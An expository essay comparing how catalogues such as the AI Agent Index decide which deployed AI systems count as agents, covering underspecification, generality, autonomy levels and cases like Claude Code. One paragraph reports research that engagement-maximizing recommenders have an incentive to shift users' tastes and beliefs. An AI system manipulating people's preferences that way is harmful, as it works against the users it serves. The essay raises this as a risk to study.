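# What counts as an AI agent: inclusion criteria in catalogues of deployed systems

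## Catalogues of AI agents and the need for an inclusion rule

An AI agent, in the loose sense now common, is a software system built around an AI model that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions, such as opening web pages, editing files or sending messages, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies with text. Several groups now publish catalogues of these systems, which list AI products and projects selected by some rule, with information on each. The catalogues vary greatly in length. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 systems as they stood on 31 December 2024. A year later, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30. The two editions are called the 2024 Index and the 2025 Index, after the years they cover. AIAgentsList.com, an online directory that the teams behind both indexes consulted, had over 600 entries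 in 2025. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 systems in a study of how people and agents interact on screen.

The later Index lists fewer than half as many agents as the earlier one because its compilers rewrote the inclusion criteria, the conditions a system must meet to enter the catalogue. They wanted to cover fewer systems in greater depth. The shorter list is not evidence that the number of agents fell during 2025. Staufer and colleagues report that research papers mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" that year outnumbered those of the previous five years combined by more than two to one. There is no agreed definition of "agent", so everyone who compiles such a catalogue has to write inclusion criteria, and these determine what it can count.

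### What a deployed agent consists of

Developers build an agent around a foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data and usually reads and writes text. By itself the model only returns output, so they add a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model tools, some form of memory and a loop in which to act. The tools are outside programs such as a web browser, a command line or a company's customer database.

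In a typical run, the user states a goal, and the scaffold passes it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do one thing, such as run a command or open a page. The scaffold executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model returns an answer or something else stops the loop. Casper and colleagues add that planning usually relies on the model writing out intermediate reasoning before it acts, and that memory can be kept either in the model itself or in a separate store.

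An agent's parts can come from different companies. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent, which works in a hosted virtual computer with a browser and a terminal. HubSpot's Breeze Agents, which businesses use to build workflows, run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies the surrounding software, and the business customer fills in prompt templates that shape what the agent does. Staufer and colleagues, who describe both products, point out that neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls or can see into the other's contribution.

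Agents are hard to identify by model or by product. The same model can power a chat window that only answers and an agent that buys things. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of legal definitions, argues that a state-of-the-art model used only to generate text has no agency, while a smaller, older model has a lot of it when placed in a loop with permission to write to a database. Ranking models by how advanced they are therefore doesn't help a cataloguer much. Classifying products is also difficult, because a chat product may answer a factual question at one moment and act on websites the next, through the same text box.

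### What a catalogue is for

Casper and colleagues started with practical questions to which they could find no clear public answers: who develops agents, in which domains people use them, what infrastructure they need, how developers evaluate them, and what guardrails limit the risks. For each system they filled in an "agent card" with 33 fields, including the underlying model, the actions available to the system and any safety testing. Staufer and colleagues increased this to 45 fields. The intended readers of the 2024 Index include users who want to know what a system can and can't do, developers comparing their product with others, auditors deciding what to test, and policymakers who need evidence. Casper's team also hoped to improve public understanding.

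Most of these readers will remember proportions. In the 2024 Index, for example, 13 of the 67 systems (19.4%) had a publicly available safety policy. The inclusion rule determined which 67 systems were counted. If it had admitted a few hundred more, the percentage could have been higher or lower without any developer changing its behaviour. A proportion from a catalogue describes only the systems that met its inclusion rule, and anyone who quotes it as a fact about "AI agents" is accepting that rule, probably without having read it.

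The easiest rule, accepting any product whose maker calls it an agent, would group together systems that have little in common. Lassiter and Bent (2026) observe in *Defining AI Agents* that people may use the word for a system that invokes tools, one that pursues an objective independently over many steps, or one that adapts its behaviour over time, and that these systems need different kinds of evaluation. Rather than rely on the label, Casper and colleagues excluded Talkdesk and Vonage's AI Virtual Assistant, among others, because they judged that these had no meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot at the time.

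### A simple rule in full

The study of interfaces by Feng and colleagues shows what an inclusion rule looks like at its plainest. They wanted to find elements of agents' user interfaces that a regulator could require, such as a button that lets the user interrupt the agent. To count as "agentic", a system had to meet four conditions at the time of the analysis:

1. It is publicly available. Either the public can use it (a private beta doesn't count), or a public paper, blog post or video demo documents its functions and interactive components in detail.
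2. It is an interactive software system. The user can interact with it continuously through a graphical interface, a command line or both.
3. It operates in multi-step workflows. The system plans, reasons and acts over two or more steps in which it takes an action.
4. It calls tools or executes actions. It uses external software to do things that a language model without a scaffold could not do alone.

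Two people could apply most of these conditions to the same product and agree on the result, which is the most important quality in such a rule. But only conditions 3 and 4 concern agency in any ordinary sense. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the conditions partly for practical reasons, since nobody can rigorously analyse a system whose details are secret. The interface requirement follows directly from their subject. A program that worked in the background for days without a user interface would fail condition 2, however independent it was.

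The resulting list includes commercial products such as ChatGPT Agent, Manus and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool), as well as nine systems from academic papers, which the broad wording of condition 1 makes easy to admit. It also includes the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Staufer and colleagues excluded GitHub Copilot from the 2025 Index as too narrow, but included Claude Code because it can do general tasks by writing code. Both decisions are reasonable because the teams had different aims, and a coding assistant suits a study of interface design as well as any other agent does.

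### A disputed word

The argument over what "agent" means is much older than language models. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the term through computer science from a 1973 paper onwards. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of 1995 listed five marks of an agent: it operates autonomously, perceives its environment, persists over a long period, adapts to change, and creates and pursues goals. In the much less demanding definition in Gerhard Weiss's 1999 textbook, an agent takes in sensory input from its environment and produces actions that affect that environment, usually without end. A thermostat meets Weiss's definition but not Russell and Norvig's, since it creates no goals. Both Index teams cite Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1996 paper, "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?", among earlier attempts at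 a definition. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

Thirty years on, the leading companies still emphasize different things when they define an agent. Lassiter and Bent compare two of their definitions. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition concerns the mechanism, requiring that the language model direct its own process and tool use and keep control over how it does the task. A program that books a trip by running through a fixed sequence of steps, with a language model filling in the details, could arguably meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's.

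Official bodies have not settled what counts as an AI agent either. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which describes AI agent systems as capable of planning and taking autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments. Each consists of at least one generative model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools. NIST limited its request to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots not set up to act autonomously.

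A month later, the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), which collects the features most often found in existing definitions. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that summarizes the paper, describes an AI agent as a partly autonomous system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of specific goals, uses tools where they help, and adapts as circumstances change. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over an extended period. According to the post, the two terms are not interchangeable, whereas NIST treats them as two names for the same thing. A catalogue of "agentic AI" on the OECD's wording would therefore omit a single agent working alone, which NIST's description covers.

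Osmond and Jego compared eleven legal and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted and binding legal definition of agentic AI in any major treaty, statute or regulation. They also object to the common practice in official texts of treating autonomy as having levels. In their view, agents differ from other AI systems in structure, and a system either has the loop of reasoning, acting and observing or it doesn't. This view has some merit and would make cataloguing simpler, but their own definition refers to "minimal human intervention", and what counts as minimal is a question of degree.

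### Criteria in place of a definition

Neither Index team chose among the existing definitions of an agent. Casper and colleagues also declined to offer a new one, citing the term's long and contentious history in fields including cybernetics, software engineering and philosophy. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a question-and-answer page on the project's website, says the criteria are meant to capture systems that could have significant impacts. Staufer and colleagues write that definitions are "nebulous" and vary by field, so they combine the elements of existing definitions that bear on a system's potential for economic and scientific impact. They add that words such as "agentic" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and imply no human-like intention.

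The compilers decline to define "agent", but in practice their list of conditions for entry serves as a definition within the catalogue. They do avoid claiming that whatever falls outside is not an agent. Avoiding that claim seems reasonable, since they chose the conditions to find consequential systems, and a system can be an agent without being consequential. Bent instead argues that the field should redefine the word, with minimum requirements for any system called an agent.

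Casper and colleagues took their criteria from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, who named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification** is the degree to which the system can reach a given goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
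- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions far ahead.

Chan and colleagues illustrate degrees of agency with the writing of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and would then search the internet for related work and compile the document without further help. The user would no longer have to say which papers were relevant, and would no longer be able to. This loss of control matters because the paper is about harm. Chan and colleagues wanted researchers to anticipate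 the damage such systems might do before they came into wide use, and they chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do.

One can argue that risks grow as systems become more agentic without saying where agents begin, and Chan and colleagues explicitly declined to treat agency as a binary property. A cataloguer has to draw a line, because each system is either on the list or off it. The wording accordingly became stricter as later writers adopted it. Casper and colleagues changed "the degree to which" a system can do something into statements that it can, though they still asked only for a combination of the properties "to some significant degree". Iyer (2025), in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, a press account of the 2024 Index, wrote that an agent "must" be able to plan and "should" be able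 to act with minimal human intervention.

By the 2025 Index, the conditions had become compulsory. Staufer and colleagues require all four: autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. They drew on Chan and colleagues and on other work, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's paper on the governance of agents, which uses four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The table matches the 2023 characteristics to the 2025 criteria by their wording.

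| Characteristic in Chan and colleagues | Nearest criterion in the 2025 Index | How they correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Generality; also goal complexity | Generality includes handling underspecified instructions, and goal complexity includes working from a high-level task |
| Directness of impact | Environmental interaction; autonomy | The one covers acting on the world through tools, the other acting without continuous input from the user |
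| Goal-directedness | Goal complexity, in part | No criterion of its own; the system must pursue high-level objectives |
| Long-term planning | Goal complexity | Planning, subgoals and decisions that depend on one another over time |

The two lists match only loosely in places. Chan and colleagues regarded autonomy as closest to directness of impact but overlapping with the other three characteristics, and they avoided it as a heading because they thought it conflated distinct things. Their list has no equivalent of generality, which requires a system to be versatile across related tasks. Their own example, a tool that takes a topic and returns a finished literature review, could therefore be excluded from the 2025 Index if it did nothing else, even though it would be markedly more agentic than a search engine by the 2023 standards.

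## Underspecified goals and generality

Underspecification and generality are different properties, though catalogues of agents tend to conflate them. Chan and colleagues use underspecification to mean how far a system can reach the goal it is given without "a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished". Generality, as the 2025 Index uses the term, is how many different goals the system could take on. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a tool that turns a topic into a finished literature review has only one job, but a good deal of freedom in how it does it.

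Underspecification here is a feature of the system, not the instruction. If someone types "book me the cheapest flight to Oslo" into a chatbot without tools, the instruction leaves the means open, but the chatbot still scores low because it can't book anything. The goal comes from people, so a system doesn't need aims of its own to score highly. Chan and colleagues compare this arrangement to the delegation studied in principal-agent theory, where one party gives another a task without saying how to complete it.

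A system that chooses its own means can search a larger space of solutions and may find better ones than a person would have. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a match remembered for its apparently confusing move 37. The freedom to choose means matters for safety because the larger space also contains solutions nobody wanted.

An instruction can also be vague about the goal itself. "Make money", which Staufer and colleagues give as an example of a high-level objective, leaves the means open, but it's fairly easy to tell whether the agent succeeded. "Make the office run better" doesn't specify what would count as success. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat the second kind as much harder to handle, and put the ability to interpret underspecified objectives at the top of their six-step scale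 of goal complexity, above balancing and sequencing many subgoals. The 2025 Index requires agents to handle "under-specified instructions", which could refer to either kind. Most products with a tool loop would pass if agents only had to choose the means, but few would if they also had to work out what the goal was.

### Breadth as a separate property

Chan and colleagues do not treat breadth as part of agency. They write that systems that work competently across many tasks and kinds of data are plausibly more useful than narrow ones, "regardless of how agentic they are". They mention Gato, a single model that plays Atari games, captions images, holds conversations and controls robots. This range shows that Gato is versatile, but not how much it can decide for itself in any one of those tasks.

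Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as a dimension of agency, though they concede that it isn't explicit in all seven of the computer-science definitions they compare. Their scale runs from G.0, for a system that can't do any task in any domain, to G.5, for one that can do every human cognitive task. An agent at G.1 has mastered one task, such as a single game, but can't transfer the skill even to closely related tasks. An agent at G.3 works across domains that call for different abilities, such as linguistic and logical ones.

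They have no separate dimension for underspecification. The closest dimension is autonomy, which they describe as the capacity to act without external direction, including step-by-step guidance. They rate four systems on both scales.

| System | Autonomy (0 to 5) | Generality (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |

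The car is rated the most autonomous of the four, but less general than an old chatbot that could only reply with text. The two authors based these ratings on their own judgement and say that consistent measurement needs further work, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. The ordering seems hard to dispute, though. A catalogue that ranked systems by generality would list the chatbot ahead of the car.

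### How the two Indexes tested for it

Casper and colleagues required breadth through an exclusion rather than through any of the four properties they adopted. They left out systems that cannot "open-endedly accomplish a diverse range of tasks", and named MentatBot, Engine and Globant's Code Fixer Agent, which propose solutions to requests for changes in a code repository.

"Open-endedly" describes how freely a system works, while "a diverse range of tasks" describes its breadth. A program that receives a bug report and decides which files to read, what to change and how to test the result has plenty of freedom, even though it has only one goal. These tools also only *propose* a fix, so they fall short on acting on the world. The exclusion could therefore rest on limited freedom, narrow breadth or limited action, and a second cataloguer applying it to a new product wouldn't know which had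 been decisive.

Judging by the systems included, the tasks also did not have to be very diverse, and variety within one field seems to have been enough. The 2024 Index had a category for niche applications, with LinkedIn's Talent Agents as its example, and another for software engineering agents, for which Casper and colleagues cite SWE-agent, an academic system.

Three requirements in the 2025 Index concern underspecified goals or generality. The first, part of the test for goal complexity, is that a user must be able to give the agent a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. This is the closest of the three to Chan and colleagues' idea. The second, the generality criterion, requires the agent to adapt to new tasks and to be versatile across related ones. The third, which Staufer and colleagues list among their practical conditions, requires the agent to be able to do general-purpose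 tasks in practice, however its maker advertises it. This excludes agents for a single domain, such as coding or legal analysis.

An imaginary legal agent searches case law, drafts contracts and checks filings for errors. When told to prepare a firm for a hearing, it plans the work itself. It would meet the requirement for underspecified goals and very likely the one for generality, since its tasks are related and varied, but it would fail the general-purpose rule. That rule is so much stricter that the generality criterion can rarely decide a case alone, because it's hard to think of a system that does general-purpose tasks but isn't versatile across related ones. Generality is also the only one of the four agency criteria for which Staufer and colleagues state neither a practical test nor a minimum level. They may not have needed one, given the stricter rule.

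How the Index categorizes a rule affects what it claims about the systems that fail it. The compilers list general-purpose use as a practical condition, so they can exclude a coding tool without denying that it is an agent. But versatility is one of the agency criteria, so a system with a single function counts as insufficiently agentic, however freely it works.

### Claude Code and GitHub Copilot

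The general-purpose rule is hardest to apply to coding tools. Staufer and colleagues print their full entry for Claude Code, and parts of it seem to describe a narrow product. Anthropic advertises it as a coding agent, and the entry says that individuals and companies use it for coding and prototyping. Its breadth comes from the actions it can take. It can work with files, run terminal commands and reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. Someone could ask it to rename ten thousand photographs by date or merge a folder of spreadsheets, and it could write and run a short program to do it. The Index also includes two other developers' tools, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

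The catalogue's compilers considered GitHub Copilot's agent but rejected it as coding-only. The closest thing to a test for this exclusion is in a prompt they gave ChatGPT while searching for candidates, which required coding agents to support MCP and "be capable of taking non coding actions as well". This is a decent test because two people applying it to the same documentation would probably agree.

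It may not justify excluding Copilot, however. Any coding assistant that can run terminal commands and reach outside tools can do non-coding work in the way Claude Code does. If Copilot's agent could do both at the end of 2025, it should have qualified under the rule as written. Excluding a product would be sound if its maker restricted it to coding, for instance by confining it to one code repository or instructing it to refuse other work, but a cataloguer would need to record the restriction. Otherwise the decision comes close to relying on how each company presents its product, contrary to the rule. Staufer and colleagues ran no experiments on the agents, so they had to infer what each tool could do from public material.

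Ignoring the advertising still seems the right policy. A company can quickly rewrite its home page, and a cataloguer who followed the marketing would have to add or drop products whose behaviour had not changed.

### Narrow systems that choose their own means

AlphaGo is a clear example of a narrow system with wide freedom, but it acted only on a Go board. Chan and colleagues describe others that companies have deployed. DeepMind and Google control cooling in data centres with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Meta, YouTube and Spotify have used the same method to recommend content. In each case the designers chose what the system should increase and let it learn how.

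Recommenders are the more troubling case. A recommender that learns to maximize engagement over a long period might find better videos for each viewer, but it might also change the viewer's tastes, since people with more predictable or more extreme tastes may be easier to keep watching. Research that Chan and colleagues cite shows that systems trained over long horizons have an incentive to influence users' preferences and beliefs in this way. This doesn't prove that any deployed recommender does so, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge evidence on both sides about several of the harms attributed to social media. But a recommender that did so would be using means that no designer specified, which is what underspecification describes.

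None of these systems would qualify for the 2025 Index. A recommender has a single function and takes no instructions from its users in the ordinary sense, so the generality criterion excludes it before the general-purpose rule applies.

### Workflows with a model in one step

Many business products combine a model with steps that a person has laid out in advance. In a developer guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, Anthropic reports that some of its customers call these products agents, while others reserve the word for systems that work independently over long periods. The guide classes all of them as "agentic systems" but distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* adds that an agent adapts to feedback and intermediate results. In *Building effective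 agents*, the programmer Simon Willison praises Schluntz and Zhang's guide for defining the term clearly and keeping to that definition. His main complaint about "agents" is that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition.

Suppose a shop uses a visual editor to draw a workflow for incoming email. A model labels each email as a complaint, an order or something else. Depending on the label, the software sends one of three template replies and updates the customer's record. This is a workflow in Anthropic's sense because a person drew every step and branch, even though the model may cope well with emails that nobody foresaw and its output affects what happens next. It should also fail the goal-complexity test in the 2025 Index, because the diagram is a set of step-by-step instructions.

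Now suppose the shop replaces the labelling step with an instruction to resolve the customer's problem, and gives the model tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and contacting the courier. The model picks a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps in an order the shop never considered. That step now contains an agent, even though the shop specified the rest of the workflow. To identify such systems, a cataloguer can check whether the system can take a sequence of actions that no person laid out. Checking only whether the next step depends on the model's output isn't enough, because that is also true of a branching workflow.

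This affects a large part of the 2025 Index, because 13 of its 30 entries are enterprise platforms. Staufer and colleagues describe these as typically "workflow builders with agentic actions within nodes". A node is one step in the workflow diagram. How independently the finished workflows run is a separate matter. The compilers assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure, so a platform is judged on something like the shop's second design, even if most customers build only something like the first.

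A platform is general because its customers can build many different things with it, but each thing they build may be narrow. The shop's complaints agent, for example, chooses how to handle complaints but does nothing else. If a cataloguer judges breadth by the whole platform and freedom to choose means by one step in one workflow, a product can meet both requirements even if no single agent built with it does. A stricter reading would require one configured agent to meet every criterion. The published criteria don't require this, though some of the 13 platforms would surely still qualify if they did.

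### Whether a catalogue should require generality

Staufer and colleagues say they included the general-purpose rule to limit the scope to the agents with the broadest impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a highly specialized agent may cause serious problems in its own domain but is unlikely to affect several sectors. A general one, they say, can carry risks from one setting into another, or behave unexpectedly in a use nobody anticipated. It could also displace workers in a wider range of jobs.

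Another argument for excluding specialists is that it reduces the work of compiling an index. People filled in the 2025 Index by hand, and its 30 entries came to 1,350 fields. Including all 95 candidates would have required 4,275. Casper and colleagues, after finishing their earlier index of 67 entries, had advised future compilers to limit either breadth or depth. But they suggested a high threshold for agency or for expected impact on society, neither of which requires excluding specialists.

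The objection is that narrow agents can be highly agentic and do widespread harm. Chan and colleagues' definition does not require breadth, and some of the harms they discuss come from systems with one function. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. This is better evidence about narrow systems than about agentic ones, because they use it to show how even low-stakes automated decisions can add up. The recommenders fit the objection more closely, and Facebook alone had almost three billion users when Chan and colleagues wrote. An agent confined to one sector can affect more people than most general-purpose products do, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could be right about sectors without having shown that narrow agents matter less.

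Even so, the general-purpose rule is a sensible way to choose a limited number of entries. A regulator can tell roughly what to examine in a narrow agent from its domain, and a specialist body may already oversee that domain, as with medicines or aviation. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose agent in advance, so a public record of its tools and safeguards is more useful. The objection is right about what makes something an agent. Freedom to choose its own means puts a system's behaviour outside its designers' control, and it can do so within a single task. The versatility requirement would therefore fit better with the general-purpose rule, among the practical conditions, than among the criteria for agency.

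Staufer and colleagues list the exclusion of domain-specific agents as a limitation and suggest that future work could cover them. The exclusion also affects the findings, since 50 of the 67 systems in the 2024 Index specialized in software engineering or computer use. A hospital comparing diagnostic agents or a law firm choosing among legal ones won't find them in the 2025 Index, no matter how independently those agents plan their work.

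## Direct action on the world and independence from the user

A system that can only reply with text may choose its own means and still change nothing directly. It lacks directness of impact, which Chan and colleagues judge by how far a system acts "without mediation or intervention by a human". A person mediates by carrying out what the system suggests, as when a doctor treats a patient based on a suggested diagnosis. A person intervenes by approving, correcting or stopping something the system would otherwise do by itself.

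A cataloguer has to find out whether the system can change anything outside the conversation and whether a person must approve the change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them itself. Only the second can change the client's portfolio. An adviser that prepared each order and waited for the client to click "confirm" could make the same changes, but only with the client's permission.

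The 2025 Index has separate criteria for the ability to change things, which it calls environmental interaction, and independence from the user, which it calls autonomy. Lassiter and Bent also separate the two in their survey. In a study of how its customers use agents, Anthropic required only the ability to act, defining an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Under this definition, a system that needed permission for every action would still count.

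### Autonomy without agency

Chan and colleagues don't think independence alone makes something an agent. They cite a 2005 book on robots that defines autonomy as being able to run for a long time without a human operator. The robots on many production lines easily meet that definition. But because these robots work strictly inside the factory and affect only the intended outcome, such as the product on the line, Chan and colleagues conclude that they are autonomous but lack agency.

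Chan and colleagues' conclusion seems right, but their reason fits badly with their own list of characteristics. A welding robot joins two pieces of steel with nobody in between, so its impact is very direct. It usually has no freedom over the means, because an engineer has specified its movements. Keeping it inside a factory limits how far the damage can spread if something goes wrong, but doesn't make its impact less direct. Since Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, it would be more consistent to say that the robots have very little of it.

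Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make a similar distinction for software in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of sums unsupervised, so it has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency but less autonomy.

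Agency in this sense depends heavily on tools, so it is close to what the 2025 Index calls environmental interaction and much narrower than agency in Chan and colleagues' sense. Even so, a catalogue that selected only for autonomy would have to include both the factory robot and the calculator loop.

### Write access and the choice of tools

To meet the environmental interaction criterion, a system must be able to use tools to change its environment substantially, beyond conversing with users. In practice, Staufer and colleagues require the ability to choose tools and write access to a computer, which is permission to create, change or delete things such as files or database records. Eight of the 13 enterprise platforms in the Index act through customer-management software, for example by updating records. Four command-line tools edit files and run terminal commands, and all five browser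 agents click, type and navigate on web pages.

Write access is fairly easy to check, but it is a much weaker requirement than "substantial changes". A program that can only add lines to a log file has write access to a computer. The wording also has to be read loosely to cover browser agents. When one books a hotel room, the important change happens on the hotel's server, where the user never had write access. NIST's condition, that a system can make persistent changes outside itself, describes the booking better.

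Whether a system chooses its own tools has little to do with its impact. A workflow that writes to the customer database at the same step every time changes the world even though the model didn't choose the tool. Requiring tool choice excludes such fixed pipelines, but the goal-complexity criterion already excludes systems that need step-by-step instructions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an agent's impact its efficacy and grade it on a scale. The grade depends on how much the agent can change and on the kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects directly.

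| What the agent can do | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained impact | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate impact | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive impact | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix is more informative than a yes-or-no test, but it has no clear place for an agent that pays an invoice or deletes a customer's records. Such an agent isn't working in a simulation, acting through a person or handling a tangible object. Much of what the indexed agents do is of this kind. The easiest fix is to read "physical" as "real", since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel presumably meant an adviser that executes trades to rank above one that only recommends them. They describe the matrix as initial guidance and say that the weightings may need adjusting.

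### The five levels of autonomy

Staufer and colleagues measure independence with Feng and colleagues' scale, which is based on the user's role. Kevin Feng worked on both papers. The examples describe the products as they were in June 2025.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Microsoft Copilot |
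| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, faces a high risk or needs approval | Devin, a software engineering agent |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs or switch it off | The AI Scientist, a research system |

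Feng and colleagues illustrate the differences between the five levels by imagining one agent at each, with the same model, tools and computer. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

At L1 the user does the research, while the agent suggests search queries and summarizes reports on request. At L2 the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They then divide the work. For example, the agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data. An L3 agent does nearly all of this itself but checks its references with the user and asks which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can request changes but can't take over.

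The L4 agent shows its plan only to inform the user. It interrupts the user to get a password or to confirm a report format it has already chosen, whereas an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. An L5 agent works around any obstacle without asking and delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and charts.

A system's level of autonomy depends on how its developer designed the interaction with the user, a choice that Feng and colleagues stress is separate from capability. A catalogue that requires a minimum level can therefore exclude a very capable system whose developer keeps the user in charge, and include a weak one that runs alone on simple tasks.

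Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI system. An agent that takes orders from a supervising agent at every step would therefore be at L1 even if no person was watching either. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, mean human intervention when they write of intervention, and Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop. A catalogue concerned with autonomy in that sense should count only humans as users.

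Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure the level. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and classes it as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate on all of them. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until the agent succeeds. However, an agent built to run alone but bad at its job would receive a low level, so the test would partly measure capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate. Staufer and colleagues instead assigned levels from public documentation.

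### Whether L2 is "intermediate" autonomy

The 2025 Index requires "at least intermediate autonomy", using Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's name for level 3 of their six-step scale. Staufer and colleagues say this corresponds to L2. The table compares the two definitions with those of the adjacent levels on each scale.

| Level | The system's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2 ("partial") | Does a range of automated tasks | Must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time |
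| Feng and colleagues, L2 | Shares the planning and the work | Shares the planning and the work, and can take control at any point |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 3 ("intermediate") | Does the majority of tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| Feng and colleagues, L3 | Plans and does most of the work | Contributes expertise and preferences when the agent asks |

The two definitions don't match. "Intermediate" is much closer to L3, where the agent also does most of the work and turns to a person for certain decisions. L2 resembles "partial" autonomy, except that an L2 user can do other tasks, whereas a "partial" system needs someone at hand. The scales can't be converted exactly, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade what a system can do by itself, while Feng and colleagues grade what its developer designed it to do.

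Setting the minimum one step too low could admit systems that the quoted wording excludes. If the real minimum is "partial", even ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate at 2, meets the autonomy criterion, and only the other criteria exclude it. OpenAI's Operator, at L2, would pass under one definition and probably fail under the other.

The mismatch probably changed little in the published list. Staufer and colleagues report a range of levels for each type of product, and every range reaches L3 or higher, so requiring the top of the range to be at least L3 would have admitted much the same products. The mismatch matters more to anyone who applies the rule to new products.

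### The levels in the 2025 Index

Most of the agents received a range of levels.

| Product or type | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as chat assistants | L1 to L3 | They carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2 to L4 | It acts on websites but needs approval for sensitive steps such as checkout |
| Claude Code | L1 to L4 | Its modes run from planning only to acting without approval |
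| Browser agents | L4 to L5 | The user has little chance to intervene during a task |
| Enterprise agents, during design | L1 to L2 | People set the triggers, actions and guardrails, sometimes with AI help |
| Enterprise agents, once deployed | L3 to L5 | An event such as a new email can start them, with nobody involved in the task |

The range for chat assistants is hard to reconcile with Staufer and colleagues' example of variation within one product. They put "regular chat" at L1 and "deep research", in which the assistant works through many sources before answering, at L3 to L5. If deep research is part of the product, the product's range should extend beyond L3.

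Deployed enterprise agents fit the scale awkwardly for a different reason. Each level describes the role of the user, meaning whoever makes the initial request, but a change in a database can start one of these agents without any request. Staufer and colleagues place HubSpot's Breeze Agents, for example, at L1 to L3 during design and at L5 when they run on automatic triggers. L5 makes sense if the user is the business that configured the agent and now only watches it, but the scale has no role for the customer whose record the agent edits.

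The requirement "at least L2" is ambiguous when a product spans a range of levels. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry compares the tool's plan mode to a simple chatbot. With auto-approve on, the tool can plan and take several steps with different tools without the user's approval. By default, it has read-only access and asks permission before editing a file or running a command. The minimum could apply to a product's highest level, its level at default settings or its lowest level. Claude Code would qualify under the first reading, but under the last it would be excluded along with ordinary ChatGPT. If the default level counted, a company could move its product in or out of the catalogue by changing a setting.

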